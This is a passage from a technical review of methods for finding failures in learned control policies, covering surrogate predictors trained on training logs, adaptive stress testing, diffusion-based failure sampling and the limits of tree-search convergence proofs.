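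Let $e_t$ be the predicted chance that an episode still running at step $t$ ends there, and $b_t$ the predicted chance that this ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

$$\sum_t \Big[\prod_{j<t} (1-e_j)\Big]\, e_t\, b_t .$$

The product is the chance that the episode has lasted until step $t$. Suppose $e$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 over three steps and $b$ is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The episode then ends at the three steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the score is 0.515. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes for each configuration. The average is useful for ranking configurations but isn't a reliable probability, because DreamTest's training data contains more than the natural share of failures.

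Imagining the episode improves failure prediction in two of the three tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept the same trained network but predicted failure directly from its representation of the configuration, the prediction score fell by more than half for the camera-guided car and by about a fifth for parking. The score hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot stays up.

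DreamTest never queries the finished policy. It predicts actions with a copy learned from the training log, which was recorded while the policy was still changing. The imagined episodes may therefore include behavior that the finished policy no longer shows. The method thus relies on data from training for its actions as well as its failure labels. Xu and colleagues list querying the real policy as future work.

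### Stale labels

The log records how the policy performed during training, so the finished policy may no longer fail in a configuration marked as a failure. Xu and colleagues call this label staleness. They measured it by re-running logged configurations with the final policy on tasks much like Indago's: parking, a humanoid that must stay up for 300 steps, and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that must stay on the road. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded failure rates that Xu and colleagues reported.

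| Task | Configurations re-run | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Labels changed | Logged failures that failed again | Logged passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.0% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.9% | 41% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 10.0% | 62% | 6% |

In parking, the final policy's outcomes differed from the log on only 2% of configurations, but these included most of the recorded failures. The log marked about 116 of the 4,547 configurations as failures. The final policy passed on 71 of these and failed on the other 45. It also failed on 20 that the log marked as passes, for a total of 65 failures. So three in five recorded failures were out of date, and nearly a third of the final policy's failures were logged as passes. A surrogate that reproduced the log perfectly would be right about the final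 policy 98% of the time, while one that predicted a pass for every configuration would be right 98.6% of the time but find no failures.

Configurations that failed in training are a good place to look for failures of the finished policy, although in two of the three tasks most of them no longer fail. In the same counts, a parking configuration that failed in training was about 86 times as likely to fail under the finished policy as one that passed. For the other two tasks the ratio was about ten.

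Some of the changes are due to chance. Each label comes from a single run, and re-running an unchanged policy would, on average, turn as many failures into passes as passes into failures. The humanoid counts, 439 and 406, are nearly equal, so they may reflect chance more than learning. Biagiola and Tonella treated only the humanoid and driving simulators as random, which makes the lopsided parking counts better evidence that training removed old failures. But even in parking, the random actions a policy takes to explore during training could explain some of the changes. Biagiola and Tonella counted a failure as recurring only if the policy failed in most of ten runs, and this stricter rule may partly explain why only one in 100 of their recorded humanoid falls recurred.

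### Rediscovered failures

About two in five of the parking failures recorded in training still occur with the finished policy, so a search that starts from them can score well by returning them unchanged. Earlier evaluations counted these as successes for the search. They are real failures that a developer should know about, but they can be found by replaying the log, without a surrogate. Counting them makes a seeded search look better at finding new failures than it is.

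In DonkeyCar, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm proposed 50 configurations per run, of which 36.8 failed on average. Of these failures, 33 were exact copies of failures in the log and 3.8 were new. With the same budget, ranking fresh random configurations by their DreamTest score found 12.2 new failures. The raw failure count would therefore have greatly overstated the genetic algorithm's success. Indago's 42 driving failures came from the same kind of seeded genetic search, so many of them may also have been copies.

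Counting distinct failures doesn't solve this. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends Indago to search for configurations that differ from one another and have a high predicted risk. It groups failing episodes by the car's path or the robot's height over time, and reports up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in driving and 40% more in parking. But its search also starts from recorded failures, and it measures difference from the tests already chosen, not from the log, so two failures already in the log would count as two discoveries if their trajectories differed.

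Xu and colleagues count a failure as novel only if its configuration matches no recorded failure when both are rounded to four decimal places. This test is lenient, because a change in the fourth decimal of one joint angle is enough to pass it, so they also grouped the novel failures by behaviour, using from 2 to 40 groups. When the search ranked random configurations, DreamTest covered the most groups at almost every setting, but some simpler surrogates covered more on DonkeyCar when there were few groups.

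### How well DreamTest predicts failures

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five surrogates whose only input is the configuration. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when failures rank above passes. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the failure rate. The table uses the fresh labels and also gives DreamTest's AUC.

| Task | Random ranking | Best simpler surrogate | DreamTest | DreamTest's AUC |
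|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 0.80 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 0.83 |

All of these rankings beat chance by a wide margin, so the logs help predict the final policy's failures. For the humanoid, DreamTest's lead over the best simpler surrogate, a classifier built on polynomial features, was not statistically significant.

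Xu and colleagues also tested configurations from outside the range of the training data. High scores here don't necessarily mean better predictions, because the harder sets contain more failures, which raise even a random ranking's score, though not its AUC.

| Configurations | Best simpler surrogate, AUPRC | DreamTest, AUPRC | DreamTest's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, goal slots not seen before | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.63 |
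| Parking, more distant starting positions | 0.083 | 0.203 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.303 | 0.327 | 0.77 |
| DonkeyCar, 20% most winding roads | 0.329 | 0.475 | 0.75 |

DreamTest ranks failures well in more extreme versions of familiar situations. With unfamiliar goal slots, its AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Its AUPRC lead over the best simpler surrogate is not significant for these slots or for the 5% most unusual torso heights. The drop for unfamiliar slots matters most for rare failures. If the failures that remain after training are mainly those that seldom occurred during it, they will resemble the new goal slots more than the winding roads.

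### New failures among 50 proposals

Xu and colleagues compared whole searches by giving every method 50 simulator runs. Each surrogate in this table is an ensemble that averages ten separately trained models.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 0.5 | at most 4 | under 1 |
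| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4 | under 1 |
| Replay of recorded failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replay always scores zero because nothing it runs can be novel. DreamTest's lead over the next-best surrogate is significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid ($p = 0.10$). With a single model instead of ten, several of its leads on the humanoid and DonkeyCar are not significant either.

The "best search" was also chosen in hindsight. Hill climbing did best in parking, with 14.5 novel failures against 6.6 for ranking, but found only 4.7 on DonkeyCar, where ranking found 12.2, so a tester with a new policy wouldn't know which to choose. A more accurate surrogate can even make a search worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest located the danger around an old DonkeyCar failure so precisely that the genetic algorithm stayed near that failure, while less accurate surrogates let the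 search drift towards others.

On DonkeyCar, random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 roads, though the final policy's 12.8% failure rate on the logged roads would predict about six. The randomly generated roads may have been easier than the logged ones. If the logged rate is the right comparison, DreamTest found about twice as many failures as expected on DonkeyCar. In parking, where the policy failed on 1.4% of logged configurations, DreamTest found about 20 times as many as that rate would predict.

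The comparison with MDPFuzz should settle whether the training history helps a search, since MDPFuzz doesn't use it. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, makes small changes to starting situations and runs the policy from each one. It keeps those that lower the policy's reward or lead to an unfamiliar sequence of states, and changes them further. In twelve hours it found about 80 to 160 crashes in each of five models.

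Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) later narrowed that result in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, it stored each episode's final state instead of its initial state, so the search altered situations in which the agent had already crashed or finished. They rewrote the method and tested it on 5,000 runs in each of seven tasks. A simpler version without the method's main feature, a preference for unfamiliar sequences, found at least as many failures in every task. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven. The exception was a simulated moon lander that failed about 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the study. A map of four million runs showed that its failures were clustered, so a search that builds on earlier failures should have had an advantage.

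MDPFuzz had only 50 runs in the DreamTest comparison, whereas Mazouni and Gotlieb used 1,000 just to fill its initial pool. The comparison shows that a training log is very useful when runs are scarce. It doesn't show whether DreamTest and a long search without the log would find the same failures. Xu and colleagues did not compare DreamTest with AST.

### From one failure in a hundred to one in a million

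The final policies in the DreamTest study failed on between 1.4% and 12.8% of logged configurations. At those rates, re-running the log produces dozens or hundreds of failures, enough to measure which labels have changed and how well a surrogate ranks the configurations. A policy that fails once in a million episodes would most likely pass on every configuration in a log of 12,000, so re-running the log would not show where it still fails.

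The overall share of changed labels wouldn't show whether the log predicts the finished policy's failures either. Suppose that a log of 100,000 episodes contains 1,000 failures, and that the finished policy fails on one of the logged configurations. If that one was a recorded failure, 99.001% of the labels are still correct. If it was a recorded pass, the figure is 98.999%. The first case would suggest that the log points to the remaining failure and the second that it doesn't, but both figures round to 99.00%.

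The best evidence on rarer failures is still Uesato and colleagues' humanoid study, in which the median policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. Replaying the failures recorded in training took about 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, so nearly all of those failures were out of date. The predictor trained on the same record needed only 33 episodes. A predictor can therefore rank configurations well even when almost all the failures in its training data are out of date, but finding one fall quickly doesn't show how many other failures it would rank as safe.

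An experiment could answer this directly, given a very reliable policy, a fast simulator, a complete training log and a large set of failures found without a surrogate. Plain Monte Carlo can supply those failures. If a policy fails once in a million episodes, collecting 300 failures takes about 300 million episodes. At 2.5 seconds of processor time per episode, as for the humanoid, that is 24 processor-years, or nine days on 1,000 processors. Uesato and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale, running 20 million humanoid episodes to check their probability estimates. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, that many would yield about 180 falls.

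The experimenter would train the surrogate on the log alone and then see where the 300 failures fall in its ranking of configurations. About three would be in the top 1% if the log held no information about them, but most would be if situations that were hard during training are still hard for the finished policy. Running each failing configuration another thousand times would show which ones are dangerous and which failed by bad luck. Repeating the test on earlier versions of the same policy, which failed once in 100 or once in 10,000 episodes, would show whether the ranking gets worse as the policy improves.

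Adaptive stress testing (AST) should be run on the same policy. If it found the failures in cases that the surrogate ranked as safe, that would justify running it even when a good training log exists.

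## Do failures come from the starting situation or from events during the episode?

A surrogate usually scores starting situations while the disturbances are random, whereas an AST adversary chooses the disturbances, usually from a start that the tester has fixed. Each method can therefore miss failures that the other finds easily, however thoroughly it searches its own space.

In the braking example, the car takes four readings of the gap to an obstacle and normally collides only if the errors add up to 8 or more. Now suppose that one start in 10,000 is tight, meaning the obstacle appears so late that errors adding up to 2 are enough to cause a collision.

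| Start | Share of starts | Chance of a collision | Collisions per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,999 in 10,000 | 0.0032% | 32 |
| Tight | 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 16 |

Tight starts cause a third of all collisions. With a surrogate trained to identify them, producing a collision takes only about six runs on average. The other two thirds come from ordinary starts, which all have the same chance of a collision. The surrogate therefore can't rank them by risk, and producing a collision from them still takes about 32,000 runs.

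AST has the opposite problem. It finds the run of four bad readings from an ordinary start, but it never tests a tight start unless the tester varies the starts. The engineer would learn that the car copes badly with a faulty sensor, but not that normal errors become dangerous when an obstacle appears late.

Re-running a failed episode 1,000 times from the same start, with fresh disturbances each time, shows whether the failure came from the starting situation or from later events. A tight start would produce about 160 collisions, and an ordinary start would almost certainly produce none. The starting pose clearly mattered a great deal for the humanoid policies of Uesato and colleagues, because their predictor found falls using only that pose.

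### What it costs to search both

The simplest way to cover more starts with AST is to repeat the search from each one. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that splitting each of their five starting settings into three parts instead of two would raise the number of searches from 32 to 243, which they consider hardly any safer. They trained a single adversary for all starts, and it settled on a solution after about 100 rounds of training, while the separate adversaries were still improving after 500. Sitorus and colleagues also trained their ship adversary across many traffic situations. They report that it can be made to work against another version of the collision avoidance system, which would spread the training effort over several tests.

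These gains depend on how the tester samples starting situations. Koren and Kochenderfer sampled them uniformly from a range. If the tester sampled them with the frequencies seen in operation, an adversary in the braking example would encounter a tight start once in 10,000 episodes, too rarely for it to learn from.

The tester could instead let the adversary choose the start as its first move and include the start's likelihood in the reward. From a tight start, four errors of 0.5 are enough for a collision, and they lower the log-likelihood by only 0.5. The rarity of the start lowers it by another 9.2, for a total score of −9.7. The collision from an ordinary start scores −8, so a perfect search over both spaces would still return that one. It would do so even if one start in 2,000 were tight, although tight starts would then cause about 70% of all collisions. If the reward left out the start's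 likelihood, the search would return a tight start however rare it was. A tester who can tell the kinds of start apart does better to search each separately and report both failures.

A surrogate can cover disturbances if the tester fixes them in advance and treats them as extra settings. This adds four numbers in the braking example but 300 in the pedestrian crossing example, where the adversary sets six numbers at each of 50 steps. The Gaussian process search of Parashar and colleagues struggled with scenarios described by 384 numbers.

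Another option is to learn a model of the whole system's dynamics and search it for a failing trajectory. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) does this, then replays the trajectory on the real system, because a trajectory that fails in the model may not fail there. In one example, the model predicted a safety score of −2.13 and the replay gave −2.01, where any negative score is a failure. DreamTest also simulates whole episodes, but it averages over their randomness instead of searching for the worst case.

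### A network that steers from images

Few studies have run AST on neural controllers. One is the pole-balancing example of Koren and colleagues, which always starts with the pole upright and everything at rest. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a more informative test, in which a small network was trained to steer a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using one camera image per second. A run fails if the aircraft strays more than 10 metres from the centre line. In 400 ordinary runs from random positions and headings, the aircraft was within about a metre of the line after 20 seconds.

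The network receives a shrunken image of 128 pixels, so an adversary that changed each pixel separately would have to choose 128 numbers every second. Julian and colleagues reduced these to one by using a verification tool that finds the image change with the largest effect on the steering, given a limit on how much any pixel may change. The adversary chooses only that limit and whether to push the steering left or right. This makes the search manageable, but the search no longer treats the policy as a black box, because the tool needs the network's weights.

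In the simplest version, the adversary could only push left or right at full strength. Tree search found no way to force the aircraft off the taxiway when pixels could change by 2.7% of the brightness range, but it found one at 2.8%. At 4%, pushing in one direction throughout was enough to force the aircraft off. That did not work at 3.5%, where the search instead found a less obvious sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left.

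The likelihoods assigned to these failures are a poor guide to how often random noise would cause them, because the reward depends only on the size of the image change. A carefully aimed pattern therefore counts as no less likely than random noise of the same size. When Julian and colleagues replaced the tool's image changes with the most effective of 5,000 random ones, at the 3.5% limit, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres, so random noise of that strength would hardly ever cause the failure.

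The search also missed the most likely failure under its own likelihood measure. With six strengths to choose from, up to 3.5%, tree search returned a failure with a log-likelihood of −250, although a search restricted to two of those six had found a more likely one, at −148. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each choice, reached −167 with six strengths. It also learned to act from any starting situation, but it took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for a tree search from a single starting situation.

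The failure depended on both the disturbances and the starting position. The aircraft had crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. Julian and colleagues ran the adversary again from other points along the taxiway, and only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. Judging by the 400 ordinary runs, a search over starting positions with clean images would probably have found nothing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a search of that kind on a different taxiing network, over six settings that include the aircraft's initial position and orientation.

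### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Unlike AST, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) tries to reproduce the full variety of failures, each in proportion to how often it would occur. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps until a structured sample remains. In DiFS, each sample is a complete sequence of disturbances:

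1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, run the policy on them and record the miss distances.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences that lead to a requested miss distance.
3. Request smaller miss distances and run the policy on the new sequences.
4. Retrain the model on the most dangerous sequences so far, and return to the third step until enough of the new sequences cause failures.

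The procedure resembles the cross-entropy method and needs a graded score for the same reason, but a diffusion model can represent several unrelated kinds of failure at once.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* compares DiFS with AST on five problems, giving both methods the same number of simulations. The researchers first collected 1,000 failures of each system with plain Monte Carlo, which took two billion runs for a simulated moon lander. They then measured coverage, the share of these failures with a generated failure nearby. The table shows results for the two hardest problems, each with 100,000 simulations per method.

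| System | Numbers in a disturbance sequence | Failure probability | Runs that fail after training, AST and DiFS | Coverage, AST and DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 400 | 0.6 in a million | 91% and 67% | 3% and 88% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 110 in a million | 41% and 69% | 0.2% and 98% |

AST did best on the lander by number of failures, but those failures resembled only 3% of the real ones. It was also unreliable on the F-16, where its failure rate varied so much across five repeats that some repeats must have produced failures almost every time and others hardly ever. The controllers in these tests were hand-written, not learned.

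The original version of DiFS uses a fixed starting situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the diffusion model the starting situation as an input. The test case is a hand-written driver that crosses an intersection using noisy measurements of one other car. The results show how much the starting situation can matter.

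| Where the other car comes from | Collisions per million ordinary runs | Training time | Runs that collide after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 16 hours | 21% | 80% |
| West | 22 | 31 hours | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 93 | 33 hours | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 757 | 90 hours | 0.5% | 90% |

Collisions were about 500 times as common when the other car came from the north as when it came from the south, with the same driver and sensor noise. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction because they expected the failures to differ too much for one model. The trained models made collisions about 150,000 times as frequent from the south, where they were rarer, but only about six times as frequent from the north.

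### AST and DiFS on a commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports the first test of AST and DiFS on a commercial driving system. The planner drives trucks for Torc Robotics and uses rules and numerical optimisation, so it is not a learned policy. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbances shift the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Warner and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 episodes, then evaluated it on 300 more.

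| | Plain Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-likelihood of a collision | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average severity (squared impact speed) | – | 165 | 115 |

AST produced more severe collisions than DiFS with less than a twentieth of the computation. But it was much worse at finding likely failures, which is AST's main aim. The noise in the DiFS collisions was about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo noise, while the AST collisions needed far more extreme noise.

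The reward probably explains much of this gap. A safe episode lost 5,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of miss distance. If the adversary had matched DiFS in both the likelihood of its noise and its collision rate, it would have lost about 1,490 points for likelihood and, on average, at least another 4,850 for safe episodes, more than 6,300 in total. With the extreme noise it actually used, it lost about 2,870 for likelihood and, on average, a few hundred for the occasional safe episode. Repeating one likely collision exactly would have scored better still, but the training algorithm keeps the adversary's choices partly random. With a penalty this large, such an adversary gains more from making a collision almost certain than from finding one that is likely to occur in operation.

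The number of episodes quoted for AST also leaves out those used for tuning. Warner and colleagues first tried 15 combinations of settings, with 300 episodes each, and the share of episodes with a collision ranged from 3% to 100%. A tester with a slow simulator might not have time to run those 4,500 episodes.

Warner and colleagues also report that AST's collisions tended to follow a single pattern, part of which served no purpose. Only a leftward shift in the other vehicle's perceived position was needed to cause the collision, but the adversary first shifted it to the right. They attribute the rightward shift to the adversary's pursuit of reward. The trained adversary still worked from slightly different starts, causing a collision in all 200 episodes in which they changed the cut-in distance by 5 metres either way.

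Four of the nine collisions DiFS found were unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Sampling in proportion to likelihood is therefore no better than AST's reward at excluding such accidents.

### Changing the reward

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed AST's reward to address unavoidable and repeated failures. They tested their changes on the hand-written driver at the pedestrian crossing.

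Their remedy for unavoidable collisions uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how a driver must respond when a situation becomes dangerous. A collision counts only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the episode. In a safe episode, the penalty depends on how long the car broke the rules instead of how close it came to the pedestrian. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, but it had broken the rules in all of those found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the episode. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

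The change would make rare failures harder to find. The rules classify a response as improper only once a collision is imminent, so most safe episodes would receive the same penalty, as they do when AST doesn't use miss distance.

To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, with each search set to find 25 failures.

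| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two faults in the driver that the ordinary search had missed in the same number of iterations. The pedestrian still caused most of the failures, and Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies to future work. The bonus also lets an unusual failure outscore a more likely one, so the tester can't assume that the highest-scoring failure is the most likely.

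An adversary can be made more realistic without finding fewer failures. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) penalises harsh or implausible driving in simulated Hong Kong traffic and rewards variety among collisions. With these extra objectives, the share of searches that produced a collision rose from 76% to 85%, and the average number of new collisions per search from 381 to 428. The adversary also came to rely mainly on hard braking, which causes many real accidents, instead of choosing among dangerous manoeuvres almost evenly. Li and colleagues didn't test a learned policy.

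### Combining an adversary with a predictor or a search over starts

*Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Moss, 2021) adds a learned predictor to AST. A car with a hand-written driving policy approaches a stopped car on a motorway while the adversary disturbs the moving car's sensors. Moss first ran an ordinary AST search of 1,000 episodes and trained a simple classifier to tell collisions from passes using the final distance between the cars and their closing speed. Moss then ran a second search with the classifier's score added to the reward.

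With strong sensor noise, the share of episodes that ended in a collision rose from 14% to 64%. With weaker noise it rose from 0.4% to about 13%, although the first search had supplied only three collisions for training. The weaker-noise result had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across ten repeats. The comparison counts 1,000 episodes for each search but leaves out the 1,000 used to train the second search's classifier.

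The classifier learns from the state of the cars at the end of an episode, when the outcome is already settled, so it works more like an improved miss distance than a forecast. It also doesn't account for how the episode started, so it can't guide the search toward tight starts. A surrogate that predicted failure from the start and the first few steps could guide the search this way, and might also let the tester stop episodes early when they are unlikely to end in failure.

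*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) searches over starting situations as well as events during the episode. It is one of the few studies of this kind on learned policies, and tests two drivers trained by reinforcement learning. An adversary learns to drive a second car to provoke collisions, and earns the full reward only for collisions in which it had kept a safe distance. A genetic algorithm then varies the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, and replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from these new starts. The driver under test can react during the replay.

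Each method had the same budget of 4,000. Dynasto used 3,000 to train the adversary and 1,000 on the starting situations, and found 60% to 70% more valid failures than an adversary that used the whole budget. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped each driver's roughly 200 distinct failures into about 12 patterns, such as changing lanes into a car alongside. Random starts produced nearly as many patterns as the genetic algorithm, so varying the starts seems to have mattered more for the variety of failures than how the starts were chosen.

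Dynasto uses no surrogate, and its reward contains no likelihood term, so the safe-distance rule is the only check on whether a failure is plausible. Its drivers failed often enough to yield hundreds of failures in a few thousand tests. A surrogate could choose the starting situations instead, which would help more with a policy that seldom fails, because each wasted run would then be a greater loss.

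### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run AST and a surrogate-guided search on the same learned policy with equal simulator budgets. One of the closest comparisons, *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), tests a tree-search planner, Bayesian optimisation, a genetic algorithm and random sampling on one controller, and counts each method's calls to the controller. But Bayesian optimisation needs a fixed number of settings, so the researchers had to use exactly three obstacles instead of a variable number. Another, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), does test learned controllers, but mainly compares two forms of Bayesian optimisation. It reports that Bayesian optimisation finds failures with less computation when it can switch between a faster simulator and a more accurate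 one than when it uses only the accurate one.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods have the same budget. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeats an experiment from *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), in which a learned test generator and random testing each had four hours. A setting in the original code changed how the simulator detected collisions, and the correct value was different for the two methods. The replication therefore ran random testing with both values.

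A fair experiment could extend the one proposed for training logs, which collects 300 failures with plain Monte Carlo and re-runs each one from its starting state. It would need a learned policy whose failures depend on both the start and the disturbances, such as one controlling a humanoid that begins in a random pose and receives random pushes. The re-runs would separate falls that came mainly from a dangerous pose from those that needed an unusual series of pushes.

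Each method would then get the same number of simulator steps, including those used for tuning and training. The comparison should include AST from a typical start, AST that also chooses the start, a surrogate over starts, a combined method and plain Monte Carlo. All would use the same definition of a fall and the same disturbance model. A surrogate trained on the policy's history should be tested twice, once with the training log provided and not counted toward the step limit, as for a developer, and once without the log, as for an outside tester.

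The main score would be the share of the 300 known falls that resemble one the method found, with separate figures for falls caused by the starting pose and falls caused by pushes. Failures of real policies may not divide as neatly as those in the braking example. The taxiing aircraft left the taxiway only when a particular series of image changes coincided with a gap in the centre line, so the experiment should also count falls that neither the pose nor the pushes would have caused alone.

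## Which guarantees of finding a failure survive

No experiment has settled whether adaptive stress testing or surrogate-guided search finds more of a learned policy's failures. A tester who wants assurance before choosing between them has to rely on proofs. Several exist, but each rests on assumptions that a trained network may not satisfy.

### A recorded failure is real

If a search runs the policy and the episode ends in a failure, the policy can fail in that simulator. This holds for any network because it assumes nothing about how the policy works. It also holds for surrogate-guided search, as long as the tester runs the episodes that the surrogate flags, since a high predicted risk doesn't prove that the policy fails.

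An engineer also wants to replay the failure. Lee and colleagues' list of seeds allows this as long as the seeds control all the randomness. But some learned policies sample their actions from a distribution that the network outputs. If such a policy uses its own random number generator, the same seeds can lead to a different episode. The recorded failure still happened, but a replay may not reproduce it. If a humanoid falls from a certain pose once in 200 runs, the tester would need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing another fall. Seeding the policy's generator too, or saving its random choices, solves the problem.

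Unseeded randomness also undermines the search itself, because the same list of seeds can then lead to different states. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* (Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues, 2011) describes a problem with random transitions of this kind that ordinary tree search with progressive widening fails to solve, however much computing power it has.

### What the convergence proof covers

Lee and colleagues write that tree search with progressive widening converges on the best path as the number of iterations grows. They cite Couëtoux and colleagues, who proposed a form of the method and discussed its convergence. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud proved convergence two years later in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (2013), but for a different rule for choosing branches.

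The rules differ in the bonus they give to neglected branches. With $N$ visits to a node and $n$ to one of its branches, the two bonuses are

$$\underbrace{c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}}_{\text{AST}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{N^{e}}{n}}}_{\text{Auger and colleagues}},$$

where the exponent $e$ is a positive number below one half. The logarithm grows much more slowly. Between 2,000 and a million visits, $\log N$ rises from 7.6 to 13.8, while $\sqrt N$ rises from 45 to 1,000. A search with the logarithmic bonus therefore waits much longer before it returns to a branch that began badly. Auger and colleagues say that they don't know whether similar results hold for anything but the polynomial bonus.

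AST departs from the proof in other ways too.

| The proof assumes | AST as published |
|---|---|
| The bonus grows as a power of the number of visits | It grows as a logarithm |
| The number of branches grows as the number of visits to the power 1/7 at most | The power is 0.85 |
| The total reward lies between 0 and 1 | Log-likelihoods have no lower limit if disturbances are normally distributed |
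| A random draw has some minimum chance of coming close to the best choice | True if the failures near the best one fill some volume, but the chance may be tiny |

Only the last row depends on the policy. The proof requires that a random choice come within $\Delta$ of the best one with probability at least $\theta\Delta^p$, for some fixed $\theta$ and $p$. A learned policy with a very narrow failure region can meet this condition only with a tiny $\theta$, so the guaranteed convergence may take a long time to begin.

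A tester could change AST to match the proof, but the resulting search would be too slow to use. For an episode of 50 steps, the proof sets the widening exponent at the root to 1/497, so the search would try a second opening disturbance only after $2^{497}$ episodes, or about $10^{150}$. At the stated rate of convergence, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/500}$, so halving it takes $2^{500}$ times as many episodes. These figures are upper limits from a general proof. A real search may do far better, but the proof wouldn't guarantee that.

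The original convergence proof for the logarithmic rule may not apply even when each node has only a few branches. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) points out that the proof requires the rewards at each node to concentrate around their average exponentially fast, which is unlikely to hold in general.

### How slow tree search can be

A search that converges in the limit may still take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a simple example in which the search can stop or go on at each step. The reward for stopping falls slightly with each step, and only a search that goes on to the very end earns the full reward. With 16 steps, stopping at the first earns 15/16, at the second 14/16, and so on down to 0 at the last, while going on all 16 times earns 1.

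The adversary in AST would have a similar problem if a policy's near misses led the search away from failures. Suppose that a car crashes only after a long series of disturbances, each of which makes the episode look safer. At every step, the miss distance then rewards the adversary for abandoning the series.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in the original proof and repaired it. Let $D$ be the number of steps and $m_d$ the number of times the search has reached the point $d$ steps along the right path. Until the search finds the full reward, stopping always looks better than going on, by at least $1/D$. The search goes on only if the bonus makes up the difference, which requires

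$$m_{d-1} \ge \exp\!\left(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\right).$$

At each point, the search also goes on at most half the time, so the number of visits at least doubles with each step back towards the start. With 16 steps, the search must therefore reach the second point at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, times. The inequality then requires $e^{16}$, or 8.9 million, visits to the first point, and $e^{17{,}356}$ episodes in total, which is more than $10^{7{,}500}$. Choosing by coin toss at each step would find the reward after 65,536 episodes on average.

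With 50 steps, the bound is a tower of about 30 exponentials. Orseau and Munos prove similar, somewhat smaller bounds for a polynomial bonus and for the rule used in the game-playing program AlphaZero. The values they give for particular depths are too large, apparently because they used natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms in their formulas, but the formulas still grow extremely fast.

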